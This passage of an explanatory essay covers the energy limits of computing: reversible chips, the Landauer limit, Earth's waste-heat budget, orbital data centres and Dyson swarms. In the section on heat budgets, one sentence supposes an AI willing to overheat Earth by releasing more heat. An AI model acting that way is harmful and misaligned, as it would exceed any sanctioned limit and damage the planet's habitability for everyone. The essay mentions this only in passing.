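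### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

The clock is also the hard part in practice. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a London start-up, tested a chip called Ice River that has the clock's power supply on the chip. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. If these factors compare the energy used without and with recovery, the adder saved 29 per cent, which matches the Science News figure. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, for *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and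 kept the logic simple.

Raghav and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh saved more energy by running their chip much more slowly. The chip is a small neural network that sorts 8-by-8-pixel pictures of arrows into up, down, left and right. It used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design did in simulation. The measurement covered the power supply that drives the network's arithmetic. The chip ran at 1 million cycles per second, while an H100 runs at 1.8 billion.

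Simulated and estimated savings are larger. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) simulated a superconducting circuit that reuses 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. Michael Frank, who studied reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories before joining Vaire, has estimated a possible energy-efficiency gain of up to 4,000 times over traditional chips, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025).

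Two features of adiabatic circuits explain why the measured savings are so much smaller. First, a transistor that switches while it still has a voltage across it loses energy in proportion to CV², and *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) notes that running more slowly does not reduce this loss. Second, the same paper explains that each gate has a pair of outputs, one of which charges and discharges in every cycle even if the data have not changed. In an ordinary chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in a typical cycle, so an adiabatic gate has to use about a tenth as much energy per switch to match an ordinary gate's total. No company sells a reversible processor for general use. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes Vaire's early chips as proofs of concept.

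### Molecular mechanical computers

The most efficient detailed designs use moving parts instead of electric charge. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler designed a computer from rods a few atoms thick. Knobs on each rod either block a crossing rod or let it slide, which is enough to make a logic gate. Drexler calculated that a gate would occupy about 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres, so 10²⁰ would fit in a cubic centimetre. Each gate would switch in a tenth of a nanosecond and release less than 10⁻²¹ joules, which is about a third of the Landauer limit at 300 K. A gate can release less than the limit because the rods slide back the way they came, which avoids erasing information.

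A complete processor would use much more energy per instruction than a single gate uses per operation, because each instruction involves many gates. Drexler estimated that a processor could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. At that efficiency, a desktop machine performing 10²¹ instructions per second would draw 100 kilowatts, about as much as fifty electric kettles.

In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), Ralph Merkle and colleagues replaced the sliding rods with stiff bars that turn on pivots, because sliding surfaces rub. In the molecular version, each pivot would be a pair of single chemical bonds. Tad Hogg and colleagues found, in a related simulation, that such a joint has a drag of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s. A joint that swings through one radian in 5 nanoseconds would then lose about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, nearly a million times less than the Landauer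 limit. This counts only the friction in one joint, and a gate needs several joints and something to drive them.

Nobody has built either machine, or has the tools to place atoms in such structures by the billion. Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics permits, without predicting when anyone will build it. His figures are evidence that the Landauer limit does not set the minimum energy for every computer. They are weak evidence of what a real machine would achieve, because nobody has measured the losses in a working gate of this kind, let alone in a processor.

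### Why refrigeration does not help

Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, it might seem that a computer on Earth could save energy by running in a freezer. But a refrigerator needs power too. Moving heat Q out of a machine at temperature T into surroundings at a higher temperature Tₐ takes work of at least

W = Q(Tₐ − T)/T

as Garrett (2026) notes in *Slysh haloes*, a paper on how to look for very cold computers around other stars. Adding the original heat gives a total of Q × Tₐ/T. For one erasure Q is kT ln 2, so the total is kTₐ ln 2, exactly what the erasure would have cost at the temperature of the surroundings.

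For example, an erasure in the superconducting vortex memory at 4.2 K releases about 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the Landauer limit at room temperature. But an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 K uses 70 joules to remove each joule of heat from something that cold. The total is 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is five times the room-temperature limit, just as the heat released in the memory is five times the limit at 4.2 K. Real refrigerators need several times more work than ideal ones.

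Cooling can still save energy overall for hardware that is far above the Landauer limit, if the hardware's losses fall faster than its temperature. Superconductors are the obvious example, because their resistance to a steady current disappears when they are cold enough. A computer can lower the limit itself only if its surroundings are already cold, as they are in space far from a star, or as the whole universe will be after it has expanded for much longer.

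The table converts between floating-point operations and elementary steps at an assumed 300 steps per 4-bit operation, the middle of the range given by Ho and colleagues. The last two rows show the whole range, from 30 to 3,000 steps.

| | Elementary steps per joule | 4-bit floating-point operations per joule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin chip | about 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | In production |
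| CMOS limit | about 10¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵, within a factor of about five | Projection by Ho and colleagues |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | Limit from physics, if every step erases a bit |
| Drexler's rod logic, gates only | more than 10²¹ | more than 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁹ | Reversible design; nobody has built it |

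## How much computing could Earth hold before heat became the limit?

The total amount of computing Earth could hold is the number of operations per joule multiplied by the power available for computing. Computers use very little of that power so far. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2026. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, less than one part in two million of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity, which totalled 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

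AI accounts for only part of this, but it is the fastest-growing part. Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025, and those focused on AI used 50 per cent more. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, and use by AI-focused data centres to triple. The energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as video generation and long chains of reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Shortages of grid connections, equipment and memory chips make much faster growth unlikely before 2030, though the agency thinks demand could exceed its projections after that.

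### Why heat runs out before fuel

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that a fusion reactor could burn, holds 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. At 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, sixty times humanity's present energy use, this fuel would last about 400 million years. But that power equals 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and releasing that much extra heat would change the climate.

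Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. Averaged over the whole surface, it absorbs about 235 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount. Seen from space, it radiates like a black surface at 255 K. The ground is warmer, at about 288 K, because the atmosphere traps heat. If computers add a fraction q to the heat Earth must lose, the Stefan–Boltzmann law requires its radiating temperature T to rise by

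ΔT = T[(1 + q)^¼ − 1] ≈ qT/4

With q = 0.01 and T = 255 K, the planet warms by about 0.6 K. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same formula at ground level, where T is 288 K and the warming is about 0.7 K.

The real warming would be greater, because the formula assumes that the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stay the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and, by climate scientists' best estimate, eventually warms the planet by 3 K. In proportion, the computers' 2.4 watts per square metre would warm it by about 1.8 K.

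Balbi and Lingam put the present heating from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre and that from human waste heat at only 0.04. The 1 per cent budget would therefore heat Earth nearly as much as all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Balbi and Lingam also checked their formula against climate simulations in which 1.2 watts per square metre was released over the continental United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula is roughly right but somewhat low.

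How much warming to accept is a choice, and computers could physically release more than 1 per cent. Sunshades in space or reflective particles in the air could keep the temperature the same by blocking one joule of sunlight for each joule that computers release. At the extreme, computers could release the full 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, but the planet's surface would be dark and grow no food. An AI willing to overheat Earth could release even more heat.

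### New heat and sunlight

The source of the electricity also affects how much heat computers add to Earth. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is new heat. Solar power beamed down from satellites adds new heat too, because the sunlight would have missed the planet. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost none, since the energy of the moving air and water would have become heat anyway.

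Solar panels fall somewhere in between. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving. This overlooks reflection, because a dark panel absorbs light that pale ground would have sent back to space. Balbi and Lingam give the new heat as

Q = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where P is the sunlight the panels absorb, A is the reflectivity of what they cover and Aₛ is their own. For perfectly black panels in place of ground that reflects 30 per cent, Q is 0.3P. If those panels also turned every joule they absorbed into electricity, they would add less than a third as much heat as a fusion plant of the same output.

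Real panels do worse. Suppose a panel reflects 5 per cent of the sunlight and turns 20 per cent into electricity, on ground that used to reflect 30 per cent. It absorbs an extra 25 joules out of every 100 and delivers 20 joules of electricity, so each joule of electricity adds 1.25 joules of heat. That is more than the 1 joule of heat released where fusion electricity is used, though a fusion plant also releases heat when it generates the electricity. Over dark ocean or forest, the same panel would add almost no heat.

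Solar power on Earth also has a limit. Perfect panels covering the entire planet would collect 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. By the same formula as before, the surface would then be about 27 K warmer, because Earth would no longer reflect any sunlight.

### How much computing fits under the ceiling

If AI used the whole 1 per cent budget, it could run 5.3 billion of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin cabinets, or about two for every three people alive. The table uses the chip's power draw, excluding cooling and other overheads, and compares the result with the efficiency limits from the previous section.

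| Efficiency | 4-bit operations per second on 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W | Power needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin chip | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W |
| CMOS limit, central estimate | 6 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹² W |
| Landauer limit at 300 K, if every step erases a bit | 10³² to 10³⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹¹ W |

The last column matters most for the argument that heat will drive AI off Earth. With today's chips, 2 × 10²⁸ operations per second would warm the planet noticeably. At the Landauer limit, the same amount of computing would need between 2 and 200 gigawatts, and data centres already use 55 gigawatts. Reversible computers could in principle need even less. Whether Earth is too small therefore depends on the technology, and anyone who claims it is should say how efficient they assume the computers are.

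But better efficiency only delays the limit if demand keeps growing. At the middle of the range, the Landauer limit allows about 60,000 times the Rubin chip's efficiency. If demand for computing grew by 15 per cent a year, it would use up that improvement in just under 80 years.

Zhu and Zhu add that AI might reduce waste heat elsewhere. For example, they think a little computing could save a great deal of fuel in ship routing. They propose counting how many joules of other waste heat each joule of computing removes. But their curves are illustrations without measured values, and they expect cheaper production to raise total demand until it overtakes the savings. Even eliminating all of humanity's energy use would make little room for more computing, because it is only a sixtieth of the 1 per cent budget.

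### When would growth reach the limit?

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when steady growth would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C. Energy demand that starts at D₀ and grows at a rate r reaches a level D after

t = ln(D/D₀)/r

years. They start from humanity's total energy use. At 1 per cent a year the answer is 1,000 years, and at 15 per cent, which they give as AI's recent rate, it is 67. Fuel lasts longer in both cases. At 15 per cent, the deuterium would run out after about 147 years.

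The calculation mixes two kinds of temperature, starting from the 255 K at which Earth radiates and ending with the ground at 373 K. Starting from the ground's 288 K instead, with the greenhouse effect unchanged, shortens the time from 67 years to about 62. Errors of this kind change the answer little because the time depends on a logarithm.

Balbi and Lingam use growth rates of 1 to 3 per cent and less extreme thresholds. They assume that 6 K of warming is enough to risk a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 K of warming, the upper atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet can lose its water to space. They find that, at 1 per cent growth, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of industrialisation. The table applies their formula starting from today's energy use, treating all of it as new heat and leaving out climate feedbacks.

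| Warming at the surface | Added heat | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 410 | 210 | 30 |
| 6 K | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 630 | 315 | 45 |
| 42 K | 9 × 10¹⁶ W | 840 | 420 | 60 |

The 15 per cent column is the least believable because Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all energy use, and data centres account for less than a third of 1 per cent of that use. (Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved into space.) If only the data centres' 55 gigawatts grew at 15 per cent a year, reaching the 1 per cent budget would take about 70 years.

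Even that would require unprecedented growth in energy supply. After about 40 years, the data centres would be using as much energy as all of humanity does now, and the world's energy supply would then have to double roughly every five years. From 1964 to 2024 it grew by 2.1 per cent a year, which means doubling about every 32 years. A small industry can grow quickly by taking power, money and workers from a large economy, but it can't keep doing so once it makes up most of the economy. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow the growth, including more expensive electricity, better efficiency and a shortage of training data.

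In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote that heat from human activity would rival the Sun's within two hundred years if it kept growing at the rate of the time, about 5 per cent a year. Growth then slowed to less than half that rate, which delays his date by centuries. Growth that later levels off looks exponential at first, so we cannot tell from a few decades of data whether it will level off or stay exponential. The physics of the limit is sound at any growth rate, but the predicted dates depend almost entirely on the rate assumed.

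### Data centres in orbit

Some companies already want to move AI off the planet. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. That month it also asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, The Next Web reported. Musk had told the World Economic Forum in January that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, and that orbit would hold more AI capacity than Earth within five.

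Computers in orbit could have nearly constant sunlight, because a satellite can stay above the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), solar panels in space can produce over five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground. The company also argues that the Sun holds 99.8 per cent of the solar system's energy and is therefore the only source that can really grow with demand. That percentage is close to the Sun's share of the solar system's mass, but it has little relevance to satellites in low orbit, which would collect a minute fraction of the Sun's light. Earth itself already absorbs 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humanity uses.

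Google published its own design, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. In its worked example, 81 satellites carrying Google's AI chips fly about 650 kilometres up in a cluster with a radius of one kilometre and exchange data by laser. They fly close together because chips that share a task must exchange data constantly, and a laser link can carry more data over a short distance. Google's engineers tested a chip in a proton beam on the ground. Its memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities only after nearly three times the radiation they expected over five years in orbit. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

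In November 2025, a start-up called Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single NVIDIA H100, then used the chip to run one language model and train another, very small one. This showed that a modern AI chip can work in orbit. It is weak evidence about cooling larger computers there, because an H100 draws about 700 watts and needs a radiator of only a square metre or two.

SpaceX's plans are much bigger. Its first design, AI1, is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across when unfolded, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). The company hopes eventually to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, nearly twice the average power used by all data centres in 2025. It estimates this would require launching about a million tonnes a year. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. Its new rocket, Starship, is meant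 to carry 100 tonnes, so the plan would take about 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day.

In its June prospectus, SpaceX expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". In August, Musk told investors that the satellites would launch in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) also gave 2027 as a possible date in October. Before the share sale, SpaceX had warned investors that the work was at an early stage, relied on unproven technologies and might never be profitable.

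### Radiators, weight and cost

A radiator in space can shed heat by pointing away from the Sun towards a 3 K background, which is why Musk described cooling as a solved problem at the January meeting. The radiator's size depends much more on its own temperature than on the coldness of space. Even a 100 K background would send back only about 1 per cent of what a 300 K radiator gives off, whereas running the radiator at 350 K instead of 300 K cuts the area needed per megawatt from 2,200 square metres to about 1,200. A flat panel that radiates from both faces needs half that area, although in low orbit some of Earth's own heat falls on it. Each gigawatt would need about a square kilometre of panels, in line with the several square kilometres that Zhu and Zhu expect for gigawatts of computing.

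This makes weight a serious problem. SpaceX assumes over 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, so a one-megawatt satellite would weigh less than ten tonnes. NVIDIA's cabinets weigh eight tonnes per megawatt, which leaves less than two tonnes for everything else, including about 2,400 square metres of solar panels, if they are 30 per cent efficient, and 1,100 square metres of radiator at 300 K. The panels and radiator would therefore have to average less than 0.6 kilograms per square metre, about the weight of seven layers of printer paper covering the same area.

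Engineers could save some of this mass by removing the cabinet's heavy frame, which hardware in orbit hardly needs, and by running the radiators hotter. SpaceX's figure may be achievable, but only with computers and panels far lighter than those in data centres now.

Cost depends mainly on the launch price. SpaceX cites NASA estimates of $18,500 per kilogram for the historical average and about $2,700 for its first Falcon 9 rockets. It wants Starship to cut the historical price by at least 99 per cent, to $185 or less. Google assumed about $200 by the mid-2030s. At ten tonnes per megawatt, launch alone would cost about $27 million for each megawatt at the Falcon 9 price and under $2 million at the Starship target.

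SpaceX can also build cheaply on the ground. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters of Colossus II, the company's newest data centre, about a quarter of the industry's usual cost. Running a megawatt for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $3.5 million for electricity. Going to orbit would save both sums, $6.2 million in all. After paying $1.85 million for launch, SpaceX would have about $4.3 million left for the solar panels, radiators and structure, or about $430 per kilogram of satellite. If it only had to match a competitor building on the ground at the usual cost, it could spend nearly three times as much. Orbit could be cheaper if Starship meets its target and SpaceX can make satellites almost as cheaply as consumer goods, but it would not be worthwhile at Falcon's launch prices.

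The calculation assumes that chips cost the same and last equally long in orbit and on Earth, but failed chips are hard to replace in orbit. SpaceX plans to test chips before launch to find weak ones, and to move work to other satellites after a failure. Crowding is another objection. The company's roughly 9,600 Starlink satellites made over 1,000 manoeuvres a day in 2025 to avoid collisions, and a million satellites would be about a hundred times as many.

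Rockets also heat the planet, a concern Zhu and Zhu raise, but the effect is minor. A Starship burns roughly a thousand tonnes of methane, which releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. If its 100 tonnes of cargo replaced 10 megawatts of computing on the ground that would have run on fuel, the launch would make up for that heat in about two months.

### Why companies want to leave now

Planetary heat is not a factor in these business plans. SpaceX talks about eventually building a terawatt of AI hardware a year. Even if it put all that hardware on the ground and every chip ran forever, reaching the 1 per cent budget would take 1,200 years.

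Its stated reason is that electricity supply is growing too slowly. US generation rose by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. The IEA also describes long waits for grid connections, strained planning systems and communities that object to new data centres. US developers are trying to avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but the IEA finds that they need to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they use, and turbines are scarce.

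The main attraction of orbit today is getting power sooner, with fewer local permits, and perhaps cheaper power later on. Land matters mostly because neighbours and planners have a say in how a company uses it. Orbit has regulators too, and SpaceX needed permission for its million satellites. Companies can also build quickly on Earth. SpaceX brought the first cluster of its original Colossus data centre into service in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91, while a new 100-megawatt site usually takes about two years. Quicker grid connections, or a few more years of expensive launches, would remove much of the commercial case for putting data centres in orbit.

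## How much computing could a star power?

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system. A computer that captured the Sun's whole output would have 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 300 billion times the 1 per cent heat budget on Earth. How much it could compute with that power depends on the temperature at which it releases its waste heat.

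### Dyson swarms

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star with an "artificial biosphere" and live on all of its light. Wright (2023) writes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that Dyson later widened the idea to cover any use of a star's energy that physics allows. Dyson declined to discuss "who would want to do these things or why".

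A solid shell around a star would drift until it hit the star, because the star's gravity would not hold it in place. A Dyson swarm avoids this problem by using a very large number of separate satellites, each in its own orbit, with a solar panel facing the star and a radiator facing away. The satellites would still need constant steering. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, warn that an unsteered swarm could become unstable within a few orbits as debris from each collision caused more collisions. Small satellites could steer without fuel by using the pressure from sunlight hitting their panels and from heat leaving their radiators.

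Builders could add satellites one at a time, so a swarm could start small. Wright very roughly estimates that humanity had put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit by 2023, enough to block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

A swarm has to give off energy as fast as it collects it. Chemical storage holds at most about one electronvolt per atom, Garrett notes, so even a battery with the mass of the Earth would be full after about 16 hours of the Sun's output. A swarm that computes with all of the Sun's light therefore gives off as much heat as the Sun does, but from a much larger and cooler surface. If a complete swarm of radius R radiates only outward, its temperature is

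T = T\*√(R\*/R)

where T\* and R\* are the temperature and radius of the star's surface. Around the Sun, whose surface is at about 5,770 K, the swarm would be at 394 K at Earth's distance, which astronomers call one astronomical unit (au). It would be at 300 K at 1.7 au.

### Bradbury's nested shells

In 1997 Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist and futurist, began working on an alternative to the "Jupiter brain", a solid computer the size of a large planet. By July 1999 he had named his design the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) objected that a computer the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior.

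His design has many nested shells of satellites. The innermost shell runs on sunlight and radiates its waste heat outward. The next shell runs on that heat and radiates it again at a lower temperature, and so on. The last shell is only slightly warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint 2.7 K radiation that fills space.

Bradbury thought a single shell might use only about 30 per cent of the star's energy, while many nested shells could use 80 to 90 per cent. Nesting would also make better use of the available elements, because builders could match the computronium to each shell's temperature, with heat-resistant materials such as titanium carbide in the inner shells and superconductors in the outer ones. He estimated that the whole machine would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thinking capacity of the human population.

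Wei Dai, who was on the same mailing list as Bradbury, called the design highly inefficient because each computer would heat all the others. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, replied that each shell would radiate only outward. An ordinary warm surface radiates in every direction it faces, but Wright describes how a shell could avoid this by using optical circulators. A circulator sends light entering its first port out of the second, and light entering the second out of a third, so the shell could accept light from inside without sending its own heat back. Wright uses this example to show that physics allows one-way shells, not as an engineering plan.

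Dai preferred a single very cold sphere that computed reversibly and sent its unwanted bits elsewhere to be erased, perhaps to black holes. Bradbury found the black hole idea interesting but doubted that anyone could cool the sphere. He pointed out that Drexler's mechanical logic, running at a billion cycles per second, would release about 10¹² watts of heat per cubic metre, which Drexler considered impossible to remove.

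### Wright's limit on erasures

Wright calculated the maximum number of bits per second that a computer could erase using a star's light. The calculation is based on entropy, because erasing a bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to the computer's surroundings, and the radiator has to carry that entropy away.

Each square metre of an ideal black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ of energy per second and (4/3)σT³ of entropy. A swarm that radiates the star's whole power L therefore sends out (4/3)L/T of entropy per second. The starlight coming in carries a little entropy of its own, (4/3)L/T\*. The difference is the most entropy the computer can add, and dividing it by k ln 2 gives the number of erasures per second:

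r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

The middle term is the ordinary Landauer limit, the power divided by the energy per erasure. The last term is the Carnot efficiency, the greatest efficiency any heat engine can reach between the temperatures T\* and T. It appears because the radiator must also get rid of the entropy that arrived with the starlight. For the Sun and a radiator at 300 K, it is 0.95.

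The factor 4/3 is consistent with the Landauer limit, even though it implies that an average erasure releases only three-quarters of kT ln 2. The limit is on entropy, and the figure of kT ln 2 assumes that all the heat leaves at temperature T. If a radiator of area A starts near absolute zero and warms up as the computer does more work, the first joules leave while it is cold, and a joule of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. Raising the temperature by a small amount dT adds 4AσT³dT to the radiated power and, after dividing by T, 4AσT²dT to the entropy radiated per second. Adding up these steps gives (4/3)AσT³, which is 4/3 times the final radiated power divided by the final temperature.

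A computer could gain the extra third only by releasing some of its heat into the parts of the radiation that behave as if they were colder than the surface. A computer whose circuits were all at temperature T could not do this, so its limit would be about a quarter lower. Garrett leaves the extra third out of his estimates to be cautious.

For the Sun, Wright's formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second at 300 K and 4.4 × 10⁴⁸ at 12 K. The colder swarm performs 26 times as many with the same power because each erasure releases less heat. *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) uses a simpler method for very hot Matrioshka brains, dividing the Sun's output by kT ln 2. This gives 4.0 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second for diamond at about 1,020 K and 2.2 × 10⁴⁶ for aluminium oxide at about 1,880 K. Wright's formula gives 4.3 × 10⁴⁶ and 1.9 × 10⁴⁶ at the same temperatures. The results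 are close because the two factors that the simpler method omits nearly cancel at these temperatures.

The formula limits erasures, so a reversible computer could perform more operations than this, as long as its radiators could handle the heat from correcting errors.

### Why nesting adds little

Wright's formula also shows whether a second shell would help. Multiplying out the last two terms shows that the number of erasures is proportional to 1/T − 1/T\*. If an inner shell at temperature T₁ passes its heat to an outer one at T₂, the total is proportional to

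(1/T₁ − 1/T\*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T\*

which is exactly what the outer shell could have done alone. For example, an inner shell at 1,000 K could perform 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ erasures per second and an outer shell at 300 K another 1.25 × 10⁴⁷. Their total is the same 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ as for a single shell at 300 K. The inner shell only takes over some of the work, and it needs its own collectors, steering and radiators.

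Nesting shells lowers the total when the engines are less than ideal. A common estimate of the efficiency of an engine that has to deliver power at a useful rate is 1 − √(T/T\*), which is lower than the Carnot efficiency. On this estimate, adding the inner shell in the example would reduce the total by about 19 per cent, because each engine the energy passes through wastes some of its capacity to do work. Wright concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best arrangement for computing at the Landauer limit.

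Nested shells can help computers that run far above the Landauer limit. Today's chips probably use tens or hundreds of thousands of times more energy than that limit, and their energy per operation does not fall in proportion to temperature, so how much they can compute depends on how much electricity the swarm can generate. Computers in one shell turn the electricity they use into heat, but if the next shell is much colder, an engine there can turn most of that heat back into electricity. A single shell at 300 K can supply its computers with at most 0.95 times the star's output. Shells at 1,000 K and 300 K can together supply 1.5 times the output, and Wright calculates 3.6 times for five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K. The totals for nested shells exceed the star's output because they count the same energy each time it is used.

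Bradbury's reasoning therefore suits inefficient computers better than the nearly perfect ones he had in mind. But computers on a shell at 1,000 K would have to work at a temperature that destroys silicon chips. Jiang and Das add that heat radiation from anything below about 1,200 K consists mostly of infrared photons with too little energy for solar cells to convert efficiently. They suggest using mirrors to concentrate the heat and engines to generate electricity from it, which would make each outer shell more complicated. The gain from 30 per cent to 80 or 90 per cent is also less impressive because better panels on a single shell could in principle match it.

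### Hot or cold?

A single shell would perform more erasures per joule if it were larger and therefore colder, but Wright argues that this would take too much material. The number of erasures rises roughly as 1/T, where T is the shell's temperature, but the radiating area rises as 1/T⁴. If each square metre has the same mass, computing grows only as the fourth root of mass. Doubling the mass adds about 19 per cent more computing, and doubling the computing takes 16 times the mass.

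| Temperature of a complete shell | Radius | Erasures per second | Erasures per joule | Erasures per second per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 au | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 K | 1.7 au | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 12 K | 1,080 au | 4.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Lowering the temperature from 300 K to 12 K multiplies the computing by 26 but requires about 390,000 times the area, so each square metre does about 1/15,000 as much. A civilisation that could build only a small swarm would do best to put it close to the star, where sunlight is most intense. The best distance for a single satellite at the Landauer limit is only 1.8 solar radii from the Sun's centre, according to Wright's formula. The satellite would reach about 4,300 K there, hot enough to melt almost any material, so in practice it would go as close as its hardware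 could survive.

As the swarm grows, its satellites begin to shade one another, and spreading them out becomes worthwhile. Wright finds that once a swarm uses about a tenth of the starlight, each extra kilogram adds very little. Curtis and colleagues follow this reasoning in taking roughly 100 K as the coldest temperature at which a Dyson sphere is likely to run.

Garrett argues for temperatures of 5 to 28 K, which objects around a star like the Sun reach at about 100 to 3,000 au. He calls a swarm in this region a Slysh halo, after the astronomer V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient structures of this kind should be cold. Small objects reach 12 K at about 540 au. The complete shell in the table has to be twice as far out to be that cold, because it can radiate only outward, while a small object radiates in every direction.

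A computer there would not need a refrigerator to benefit from the lower Landauer limit or to use some superconductors. Around a star like the Sun, the best-known high-temperature superconductors would work beyond about 9 au, magnesium diboride beyond 51 au and niobium beyond 900 au.

Garrett accepts Wright's calculations, and Wright agrees that the coldest shell is the most efficient if mass does not matter. They disagree about what a civilisation would run short of. A civilisation short of material should run its shell hot to get the most computing from each kilogram, while one short of energy should run it cold to get the most from each joule. Garrett thinks that over a very long life the energy saved would outweigh the resources needed to build the shell, and that using thin films made from comets and other small bodies would reduce those resources.

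His argument is strongest for a civilisation that already captures nearly all of its star's light or runs on stored fuel, and weaker for the partial haloes he hopes to detect with telescopes. One of his examples gives off 7 × 10¹⁹ watts at 12 K, about one five-millionth of the Sun's output. If its owners moved the same panels in to about 1.2 au, where they would run at 300 K, the panels would collect 390,000 times as much power and could perform about 15,000 times as many erasures per second. They would still use only 7 per cent of the Sun's light. Staying in the cold would save no energy, because sunlight that misses the panels is lost anyway. The owners might still prefer the cold because superconductors work there or because comets are plentiful.

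A star's lifetime also matters if total energy is the limit on computing. Garrett's example of a small red star, an M5 dwarf, has only 0.0015 times the Sun's luminosity, but stars like it can shine for around 10¹² years, about a hundred times as long as the Sun. Over its life it would supply roughly 15 per cent as much energy as the Sun. Small objects would also be as cold as 12 K at only 21 au from the star, much closer than they would be around the Sun.

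### Is there enough light in the cold?

At 550 au, sunlight delivers 0.0045 watts per square metre, about 300,000 times less than at Earth. A cold computer there would seem to need enormous solar panels as well as its enormous radiators.

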